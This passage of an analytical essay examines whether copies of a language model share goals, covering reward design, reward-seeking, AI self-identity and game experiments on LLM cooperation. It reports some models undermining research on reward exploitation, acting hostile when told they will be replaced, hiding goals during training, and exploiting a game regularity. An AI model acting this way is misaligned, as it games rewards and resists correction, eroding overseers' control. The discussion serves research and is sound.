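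Helping raises the expected number of working modules from 1.1 to 1.5. But if the developer rewards each instance for its own module, helping lowers A's expected reward by 0.2, so training makes A less likely to help. A model that cared about both rewards would help and receive less reward than one that cared only about its own.

A developer could instead reward both instances for the whole project, and then helping would be rewarded. But a shared reward is a noisier signal, so a developer who can test each module on its own will tend to score them separately, even if the company only wants the whole project to work.

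If training episodes don't interact, this pressure disappears. A model that works alone on each problem has no other copy to help, so it earns about the same reward whether it cares about the current episode or about every copy's reward. It may earn slightly less if it spends time thinking about other episodes.

What the model learned before reinforcement learning may then matter more. Much of the training text uses one name for all instances of an AI system, as if they were a single individual. Some developers also train a consistent character into a model. A model that came to pursue reward after such training might seek it for everything that goes by that name.

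One tentative estimate for near-future reward-seekers gives 55% to on-episode reward-seeking and 45% to beyond-episode reward-seeking, with the latter split into 20% for models that act on the wider goal during training and 25% for models that hold back during training so that the goal survives. On-episode reward-seeking is favoured mainly because some interaction between episodes in training seems likely, models' ideas of themselves seem easy to change, and near-future models probably won't be good at protecting a goal from training.

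These figures are judgements about a question that nobody has measured well. They cover only reward-seekers, not models that follow instructions or have an agent-neutral goal, so they don't mean that two copies of a model have a 45% chance of sharing a goal.

### Sub-agents and other instances of oneself

In a forum comment, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke agrees that training several agents together could plausibly narrow a model's goals to its own episode. But he thinks that training a single agent on tasks too large for one context pushes the other way, and that this is currently much more common.

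Such an agent may hand parts of the task to *sub-agents*, which are other instances of itself. It may also go through *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the earlier contents of a full context so that work can continue. Either way, the agent does better if it treats the other instances' work as part of its own. Meinke suggests that this could favour a goal that extends across instances.

This is a serious argument, and it fits how developers now use language models. But the instances in his example share a task, and if they also share its reward, they belong to a single episode in Redwood's sense. An on-episode reward-seeker would then cooperate with its sub-agents as readily as a beyond-episode one, so training on such tasks can't show whether a model has learned "the instances working on my task are me" or "all instances of my weights are me".

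The difference would appear when a copy was working for somebody else. If Ana's assistant had learned the narrow version, it would cooperate with the sub-agents it had sent to search for tables and compete with Ben's assistant for the last table. If it had learned the wide version, it might care about the reward Ben's assistant received as much as its own.

A developer could reward each sub-agent for its own part, as with the software modules. Work that looks like teamwork would then train each instance to attend to that part. An analyst who hears that a model "was trained with sub-agents" should therefore find out what each one was rewarded for.

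Meinke also cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit its rewards tried to undermine research on preventing such exploitation, so that future instances could get reward more easily. He calls this mild evidence that the model valued reward beyond its own episode. The experimenters had deliberately produced a model that exploited its rewards, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained for ordinary use.

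### How easily a model's idea of itself can change

*The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, describes two more ways an instance could define the boundary of itself. The instance could identify with a *persona*, the character that its training and prompt produce, or with a *scaffolded system*, the model together with its tools, prompts and memory.

How training assigns reward and what a model treats as its own can both separate copies that share weights. If one company prompts a model to be a cautious accountant and another prompts the same model to be an eager salesman, instances that identify with their persona might not count each other as themselves. The accountant might instead identify with a different model that plays the same character. The paper also describes a possible collective of instances that sacrifices some members for the whole, as a hive sacrifices bees,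 which is close to Shulman's superorganism.

According to *The Artificial Self*, telling a model to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. The paper also finds that models generally prefer coherent identities but differ in which ones they favour, and that a conversation partner's assumptions can change how a model describes itself.

Some of the paper's examples concern what a model does when it learns that a newer model will replace its weights. Researchers have provoked hostile behaviour this way in simulated tests. The paper argues that the news needn't seem like a threat to a model that identifies with its whole family of models, because replacement would then be more like growing older. A model that identifies only with its own weights could have the same goal, "I continue", and differ only in what it counts as "I".

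The training record may therefore not be enough for an analyst. Two copies with identical weights and training histories could treat each other as one agent under one system prompt and as separate agents under another, so the prompts belong in the analysis alongside the reward function.

Asking the model whether it regards its copies as itself won't settle the matter either, because, as *The Artificial Self* points out, a model may have no settled preference before somebody asks and will still give an answer that suits the conversation. A more informative test would give two copies separate tasks that need the same scarce resource, tell them in some trials that they are one system and in others that they are separate, and record which one gives way. If the copies share only when the prompt calls them one system, their cooperation depends on the prompt and may stop if the wording changes.

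## What copies of one language model do in games with partly opposed interests

Long and Teplica tested whether language models cooperate more when told in the prompt that they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game in which a player always earns more by contributing nothing, but two players who both contribute earn more than two who don't. In most of the games, however, the players were not copies of the same model.

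### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B. In half of the games, they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other half, they told each model that it was playing itself, so GPT-4o's prompt named GPT-4o as the opponent when the opponent was Sonnet 4. Some prompts also included an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, others included an instruction to prioritise the model's own payoff, and neutral prompts contained only the rules. They ran each combination for 100 games of 20 rounds.

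The table shows how much more or less a model contributed per round, out of 10 points, when the prompt said it faced itself. It covers the games in which both players had the same kind of prompt. The first number in each cell comes from the original wording and the second from a reworded repeat.

| Model | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +0.3 | +3.0, then +0.1 |
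| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4, then −0.3 | +0.5, then +0.2 | +3.3, then +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1, then +0.4 | +0.2, then −0.2 | +2.0, then −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8, then −0.1 | +0.1, then −0.4 | +2.6, then −0.6 |

Under the original wording, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy, and collective models gave less. If a model counted its copies as part of itself, we would expect it to give more in both cases. Long and Teplica suggest that collective models may have been wary of an opponent with their own abilities. This is a guess, because the models seldom mentioned playing themselves in their written reasoning.

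The repeat changed three things at once. Another model rephrased the prompts, the experimenters no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution, and they stopped restating the rules and the opponent's name every round. The restatements may have mattered a good deal. In one game, Sonnet 4's output included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent, and a statement that the framing was getting more competitive.

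After these changes, the gains of two to three points under selfish prompts shrank to half a point or less, or turned into losses. No gap was larger than 1.3 points in any of the nine combinations of prompts. Long and Teplica describe the original differences as conserved, but this description fits their numbers poorly, at least for selfish models.

Real copies played each other only in the last experiment, which put four instances of one model in each game, all with the same kind of prompt. Because they were copies whether or not the prompt said so, the comparison isolates the effect of being told. Under the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more, the reverse of the effect under that prompt in the original two-player games. Under the selfish prompt, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told, Llama 4 contributed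 less after the first five rounds, and Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any prompt. With 50 games per condition, 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Four copies of Llama 4 with neutral prompts gradually contributed less, towards nothing, even when they knew that they were playing copies, while four copies of Qwen3 with collective prompts settled at around 8 points out of 10. The incentive to free-ride is also stronger with four players. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, each contributed point returns 0.4 to its contributor, compared with 0.8 when there are two players.

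All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the points had no consequences outside the game. The results are still evidence against any simple rule that recognising a copy leads to cooperation, because the effect was to increase cooperation in some cases and reduce it in others, depending on the prompt, the number of players and the model.

### Playing one round for one's own points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simpler task, with a prompt that described a game and told each model to maximise its own total points. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

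Without any help, the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in only about a fifth of its public goods decisions. Earlier studies had attributed this kind of free-riding to reasoning models, but Tewolde and colleagues found it in non-reasoning models too.

Most of these games weren't between copies. The experimenters used six players, two of which were Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and tried every combination. In a two-player game, 6 of the 36 match-ups paired a player with itself, and two more paired the two versions of Gemini. The prompt said only "another player", so a model couldn't know when it faced a copy. But a model that defects in every match-up also defects against its copies, so the near-universal defection includes games between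 copies.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of *mechanism*, meaning a change to the rules that lets self-interested players cooperate:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players meet new partners each round and see their partners' records. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
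- *Mediation.* Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan they have all seen.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a contract makes any lone defector give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can get a similar result without transferring points. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by refusing.

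The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.32 | not measured |
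| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of mechanism can support full cooperation between entirely selfish players. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation. Reputation did worst of the mechanisms. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

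Another model classified the players' written reasons, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. These reasons fit the theory, though they may not be what caused the players' choices. An analyst who sees two copies honour a contract therefore shouldn't infer that they had a common interest before they signed it.

As selection eliminates some models, copies of the remaining ones meet more often. But without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, average payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models died out. Cooperation rose only where the rules rewarded it.

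### Meeting the same copy hundreds of times

Repetition restored a good deal of cooperation between mixed players, but cooperation between copies can still break down. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of one open model play each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the copies to aim for long-term cumulative reward and informed them that another round would very probably follow. They varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80.

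The study covered seven models in four games, or 28 combinations. In 10 of these, the copies cooperated at least 95% of the time however much history they were given. In the other 18, cooperation fell as the history grew. With the same instruction and payoffs, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions when given two past rounds and in 20.6% when given 80.

Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in view for many rounds and provokes more retaliation. They tested this by replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length. This restored much of the cooperation, so the length of the text was not the main problem. Asking the models to act without reasoning first also often reduced the decline in cooperation.

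They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, depending on the game. They selected the training samples for their reasoning style, but 98% of the samples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

These results extend GovSim (2024), a simulation in which Piatti and colleagues had societies of language-model agents manage a common resource. Liu and colleagues report that most of those societies failed to keep cooperating. Their own 10 stable combinations show that even small open models can avoid this failure, but only in games with two or three players and few actions, which are much simpler than managing a shared resource.

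### Contributing when it helps nobody

Successful cooperation between copies can also be misleading. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of one model play a ten-round game. Each player began with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each round. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a probability stated in the prompt.

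If every player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens, which averages out to 20 when the risk is 50%. So the group should pay when the risk is above 50% and pay nothing when it is below. The players' interests are mixed because whoever pays less within a group ends up with more, unless the catastrophe is certain and the group misses the target.

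Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive risk level, from 10% to 100%, while Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. A risk of zero is the most informative case, because paying then lowers a player's own payoff and helps no one else. The table gives the average total paid at zero risk, out of 40, under three prompts. The first described a climate account that the group "must" fill, the second removed such language, and the third also said that only the player's own cash mattered.

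| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Own cash stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Six copies of Gemini each pay exactly their share whether or not there is anything to protect, so this apparent teamwork can't show that they care about the group. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may simply be an obvious number to settle on. When the experimenters deleted the prompt's two hints at an equal split, Gemini kept paying an equal share, which it could still work out from the target, while Qwen3 paid far more than that.

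In separate calls, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly identified whether paying or keeping had the higher expected value. Their answers changed with the risk but their contributions barely did, so a lack of relevant knowledge does not explain the contributions either. Once the prompt stated the goal, only Luna moved from paying little at low risk (7.7 units) to paying its share at high risk (20.1).

Copies can also fail together because they behave alike. Qwen3 typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If six copies do this, the pool stops at 108 units, short of the target. Qwen3's groups reached the target in 2% of games, although all of them would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous move in the last round. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen3 player reached it in 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always did.

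Huynh and colleagues also had single models play with five scripted players. Some scripts made any contribution a waste because the other players either never paid or always paid the maximum. No model consistently kept all its money in those cases. Qwen3 and Grok kept paying after the outcome was settled. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of these payments may have been arithmetic mistakes.

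The study covers one game, played ten times per condition, with one model from each of five providers. It tried only one wording of the selfish goal and included no matching instruction to maximise the group's payoff. The drop at zero risk could therefore come from having any clear goal, rather than a selfish one in particular.

When agents imitate higher earners, the result depends on which payoffs they compare. Huynh and colleagues simulated this process. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen3, which tended to pay less than the others. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. With 30 agents mixing at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and Gemini's groups reached the target.

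Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had already studied how cooperation evolves in the donor game, where one player can give something up so that another gains more than the first loses. They tested each model only against copies of itself, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, and cooperation evolved differently across base models. Huynh and colleagues summarise a 2026 follow-up by a team that included both Vallinder and Hughes. In that study, players came to defect when their prompts evolved under selection between individuals, but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. So for prompt selection, as for training, one has to ask whether each copy is scored alone or the copies are scored together.

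### Helping at a known price

An experimenter can test whether a model follows its own payoff or the group's by holding the group's payoff fixed and changing the model's share of it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) does this with a game about safety checks. Each of two agents has to choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks for the other pays a fee and gives up a small task of its own worth 0.35.

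If both agents choose safely, the team earns a prize worth 1 in total, of which the agent under test receives a set share. Scripted partners always do their part, so the team gets the prize if and only if that agent checks. A further 0.15 for its own safe choice arrives either way and cancels out. Checking therefore earns it its share minus the fee, and not checking earns it 0.35. Helping pays when

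share > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10, an agent breaks even on helping when its share is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by helping, while the two agents together gain 0.70, including 0.15 that the partner earns because the warning lets it choose safely. Changing the share changes an agent's own incentive to help but not what is best for the pair.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model at nine different fees. GPT-5.6 Sol began to help at close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013. It always helped when helping would raise its payoff by 0.05 and never when helping would lower it by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, was nearly as close, with an average error of 0.024.

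Claude Fable 5 hardly responded to the boundary. It helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although its switching point was close to the prediction, with an error of 0.030. Both models correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff. In some of their written reasons, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

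Opus helped in 46.3% of all the decisions where helping meant a loss, but in only 14.8% of those just below the boundary, where the loss was 0.05. It must therefore have helped more than 46.3% of the time when the loss was larger. The average hides this pattern, which is odd for an agent that weighs its own loss against another's safety.

The scripts simplify the calculation, since a model doesn't have to guess what its partner will do, but they also mean that no model played a copy of itself. Malenfant also ran the game without scripts. He reports each of those runs under a single model's name, so the two players were probably copies of the same model.

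In the unscripted game with a fee of 0.20, suppose each player counts only its own rewards, including half of the team prize. Each gets 0.45 if both check and 0.35 if neither does. If only one checks, that player loses 0.20 and the other gets 0.50. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and the ranking is the same for any fee between 0.15 and 0.30. Below 0.15, checking is worthwhile for each player if the other checks. Above 0.30, the pair does better if neither checks.

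Sol still checked in 98.9% of cases at a fee of 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30, but in only 4.4% at 0.40. Fable 5, which had almost always helped before, checked in only 5.6% of cases at 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol was the more helpful model here, although it had followed its private share precisely when its partners were scripted.

Sol's behaviour is consistent with pursuing the pair's average score, which is how Malenfant scores a whole episode. It might also reflect an expectation that a similar player will make the same choice, which is a separate reason to cooperate. Either way, testing only one version of the game would not have revealed a stable willingness to help.

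A high team score doesn't establish that agents helped each other. Malenfant automatically improved the prompts of a model called Muse Spark 1.1, and its team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while its checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a regularity in the game, which was that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this regularity, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Two agents using such a prompt would appear to cooperate very well even though neither was helping the other.

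### What an instruction to maximise points assigns

The payoff tables in these experiments set out the goals the experimenter gave the players. When a prompt tells GPT-5.2 to maximise its own points and it defects, it is following instructions, as Ana's restaurant assistant does when it takes the last table. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would prefer its own gain to its copy's if nobody had given it a goal.

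Leaving the goal out of the prompt doesn't reveal a model's own preference. When the risk was zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9 units if the prompt stated no goal and 0.3 units if it stated one. It might have paid the larger amount out of concern for the group, a habit of splitting things equally, or a guess about what the experimenter wanted. Concern for the group is the least likely explanation, since the payment helped nobody.

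Fable 5 identified the action with the higher assigned payoff but usually chose the other one. The assigned payoffs would therefore have predicted its behaviour badly, which makes them hard to treat as the model's own. A new payoff table could include added value for its partner's safety, but that table would fail to predict its behaviour in the unscripted game.

Games with assigned payoffs may be close enough to the situation of a developer who plans to tell two copies of a sales agent to maximise their own sales. *CoopEval* suggests that recent models act on such instructions, and that the developer should expect the copies to compete unless a contract or some other rule rewards cooperation. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what the copies would do with a goal acquired in training, because the points were only numbers in a prompt and winning them did not change the model's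 weights.

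## When shared code produces cooperation without common interests

Two copies of a model that want incompatible things may still cooperate because they run the same code. In the prize game, A and B each do best by claiming while the other waits. But if they run the same code in matching situations, they will presumably make the same choice, so either both wait (½ each) or both claim (¼ each). Both copies prefer the first outcome. One could argue that their separate rewards therefore hardly matter to an analyst, because the copies will cooperate as reliably as a team and the outcomes they disagree about can't happen.

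Philosophers and computer scientists have developed this objection in several forms, which differ in how one agent's choice is connected to the other's.

### The twin in the other cell

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines two separated prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves the money, the other receives $1 million. If both leave it, each gets $1 million, and if both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner gets $1,000 more by taking the money, whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

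Now suppose that the other prisoner is your replica. People who leave the thousand will usually get the million, because their replica will usually have left his thousand too. Lewis argues that this is the same puzzle as Newcomb's Problem, in which you get a million only if a predictor has foreseen that you will leave the thousand. Here the replica's choice serves as the prediction. Robert Nozick had described the dilemma between twins ten years earlier.

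The replica doesn't have to match your choices very reliably. If it chooses as you do with probability *s*, leaving the money is worth *s* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is better on average once *s* exceeds 0.5005, barely more than a coin toss. The prize game requires a more reliable replica. Waiting is worth ½*s* and claiming is worth ¼*s* + (1 − *s*), so waiting is better only if *s* is above 0.8.

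These averages treat your choice as evidence about your replica's. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best such average. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action would cause, and nothing you do affects what your replica does. Lewis sides with causal decision theory and thinks it rational to take the thousand "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because taking it makes you $1,000 richer whether or not the other prisoner has left his money.

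This reply has an obvious drawback, since two causal reasoners who are exact copies get $1,000 each, while two evidential reasoners get $1 million each. But it also exposes a gap in the objection, because likeness ensures that the copies do the same thing, not that they cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in almost every one-shot dilemma, so two copies of such a model would usually both defect.

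Lewis and his opponents also accept the same payoff table, and they agree that a prisoner would rather have $1,001,000 than $1 million. If the prisoners' interests coincided, they wouldn't face a dilemma.

### Reasoning to the same answer

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reports a 1983 experiment in which he invited twenty friends to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the other player got nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

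Hofstadter's argument for cooperating applies to anyone who relies on reasoning alone, not just to replicas. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different states will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. If reasoning also dictates an answer to the dilemma, all ideal reasoners will reach it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way *superrational*.

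Of the first seven friends whose answers Hofstadter reports, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the question but decided that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Lewis gives the same reply. Nagel could also have objected that the twenty friends were only somewhat alike, but that objection would be weaker for two copies of one model.

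*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes the superrational method for symmetric games. Superrational players consider only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both do the same thing, and pick the best outcome there. An ordinary player holds the other's action fixed and compares the payoffs in one column. The payoffs are the same for both kinds of player, and Fourny assumes the players are selfish. Hofstadter likewise told his friends to maximise their own winnings rather than the total the magazine paid out.

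Hofstadter also invented a game in which likeness is much less useful. A trillionaire tells twenty leading rational thinkers that he will give $1 billion to one of them if that person is the only one to send him a telegram. The winner may not share the money. If all twenty reach the same definite answer, either they all send telegrams or none of them does, and nobody wins. They can do better if each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, because exactly one then arrives about 38% of the time. All twenty can agree on this policy even though each hopes to be the winner.

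### Programs that compare their code

Causal reasoners can also have reason to cooperate if their agents can read each other's code. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, two programmers each submit a program to a shared computer, and the programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma on their behalf. Each program can compare its text with the other's. Suppose both programmers submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are the same and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. Neither programmer can gain by switching alone, because the other's program would defect and the programmer who switched would get at most the payoff for mutual defection.

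Lewis's reply does not apply here, because a programmer's choice of program does affect what the other program does. The programmers still have separate payoffs, and each would prefer to defect against a cooperator if the other program couldn't detect it. The arrangement is also fragile, because two programs that behaved identically but differed in one comment would defect against each other.

Identical programs can serve some owners better than others. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its *threat point*, the most it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs can have the same text and still act differently because each can check which player it represents.

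Chicken is an example. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver gets 6 for driving straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Suppose both owners submit the same program. If the two programs' texts match, it drives straight for player 1 and swerves for player 2. Otherwise, it drives straight. The agents never crash, but player 1 always gets 6 and player 2 always gets 2. Player 2's owner can't do better with a different program, because player 1's program would then drive straight anyway.

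### Cooperating on the strength of one number

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that a single number can be enough for cooperation. Two *principals*, the people or firms for whom the agents act, each submit a policy, and each agent sees a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In the simplest version, each policy is a threshold, and an agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold. That number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

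Suppose that cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1. If both principals set a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate. If one principal lowered its threshold to 0.9 to gain from defecting, its agent would defect 20% of the time and gain 0.2 points on average. But the gap of 0.1 would also make the other agent defect 10% of the time, which would lose the first principal 0.3 points on average, for a net loss of 0.1.

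Defection remains an equilibrium too. If both thresholds are zero or lower, the agents defect even against exact copies. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialized two neural networks and trained each in turn to respond to the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation after the researchers first taught them to use the signal, by training them to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents.

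*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use such a signal. The prompt described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points, and gave the similarity between the agents' decision-making as a percentage. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, typically treating the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as Lewis would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. Each decision had only ten samples.

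The researchers had another model classify the players' written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, and appeals to total welfare were mostly absent. The written reasons may not be what caused the choices, but they are what one would expect from agents that cooperate because they are alike, even though their interests are separate.

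Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated at high scores when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which shouldn't have affected their choice.

### What likeness leaves unsettled in Chicken

These arguments concern which joint outcomes the agents can reach or should expect. They leave each agent's ranking of those outcomes as it was.

In some cases the ranking makes no difference to behaviour. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies in a symmetric game, if they expect the others to match any change of policy, must settle on the shared policy that is best for each copy and for the total. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, that policy is to cooperate, and a common interest would not change what the copies do. So the objection is right about copies that can't act differently from each other and that take this into account.

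In Chicken, acting alike gives copies less than they could otherwise get. If they must both take the same definite action, the best they can do is swerve, for 3 points each. They do better if they run the same policy but randomise separately. If each drives straight with probability *p*, each gets on average

3(1 − *p*)² + (6 + 2)*p*(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* − 5*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 0.2, where it equals 3.2.

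Causal reasoners who use the same strategy would drive straight more often. Against a driver who goes straight with probability *p*, swerving has an expected payoff of 3 − *p* and driving straight has one of 6(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium and gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.4.

The copies could also share a coin, with A driving straight on heads and B on tails.

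| How the copies choose | Both swerve | One drives straight | Crash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium (*p* = 0.6) | 16% | 48% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Same definite action | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Best shared policy (*p* = 0.2) | 64% | 32% | 4% | 3.2 |
| Shared coin | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |

The coin helps only if the copies know which of them is A. If two copies have identical contexts and both see heads, they have no basis for acting differently. Once they have labels, the arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because the loser of the toss gets 2 by swerving and would get 0 by driving on.

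The copies' interests still conflict at every stage. If A could change its policy without changing B's, it would abandon the best shared policy and always drive straight. A would then average 4.8 and B 1.6. With the coin, whichever copy loses the toss would rather have won it. Even before the toss, the copies would agree to use a coin but disagree about which one, because A would prefer one that favours heads. If heads came up 70% of the time, A would average 4.8 and B 3.2.

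### A team that does worse by acting alike

Acting alike can also harm agents that have no conflict of interest. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues, shows this with the two taxis, Auto and Mobile, when each has both permits and each receives 2 if one drives home and the other to work. If they run one policy that names a destination, both drive to the same place and each receives 1. If the policy tells each to toss its own coin, each receives 1.5 on average, because identical instructions can't guarantee that they split up.

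Sometimes the team does better if every member takes the same action. In another example, ten robots each choose action *a*, *b* or *c*. They receive 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* the rest of the time, exactly one would choose *b* in only 39% of attempts, so the best shared policy is for all to choose *a*.

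Emmons and colleagues also generated random team games with two to five players and two to five actions. In 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size, the best shared policy they found involved randomising. They prove that, except in certain degenerate games, a team whose best shared policy involves randomising could do better if its members changed their policies in different ways.

But a common payoff makes a shared policy more stable. Emmons and colleagues prove that once a team has a shared policy that no small shared change can improve, no member can raise the payoff by changing its own policy alone. In Chicken, if each driver receives the sum of both payoffs, the best shared policy is still to drive straight with probability 0.2. A driver whose partner follows that policy gets 6.4 whether it swerves or drives straight, so it gains nothing by deviating. With separate payoffs,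 the same driver would gain 1.6 by always driving straight. Two pairs of copies could therefore run the same policy with the same results, but only the pair with separate payoffs would have a reason to deviate.

### Counting a copy's payoff as one's own

An agent might instead cooperate because it counts its copy's payoff as its own. This *identification* changes the game. In the two-player public goods game, an agent that adds its copy's points to its own has the same incentives as if the developer had pooled the points. It does better by contributing regardless of what the copy does, so it no longer faces a dilemma and doesn't need an argument about twins to cooperate.

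If both copies choose at the same time and know nothing about each other's choice, likeness and identification can lead to the same behaviour. If a copy learns something about the other's choice, likeness and identification can lead to different behaviour, as the table shows for A.

| What A goes by | B's choice unknown | B has contributed | B has withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, B's choice taken as independent | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
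| Own points, B's choice expected to match | Contribute | Withhold | Withhold |
| Both copies' points | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute |

Once A knows what B did, A learns nothing more about B's choice from its own. If B contributed, A gets 18 by withholding and 16 by contributing, so an agent that relied on its likeness to B now has a reason to withhold. The test is imperfect because an agent that had settled in advance on one policy for every position might still contribute.

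The two kinds of cooperation also end for different reasons. If A cooperates because B is similar to it, learning about B's choice can lead A to stop. If A cooperates because it identifies with B, it can continue after learning this, but it may stop if a new system prompt changes what A counts as itself.

### When copies are poor evidence about each other

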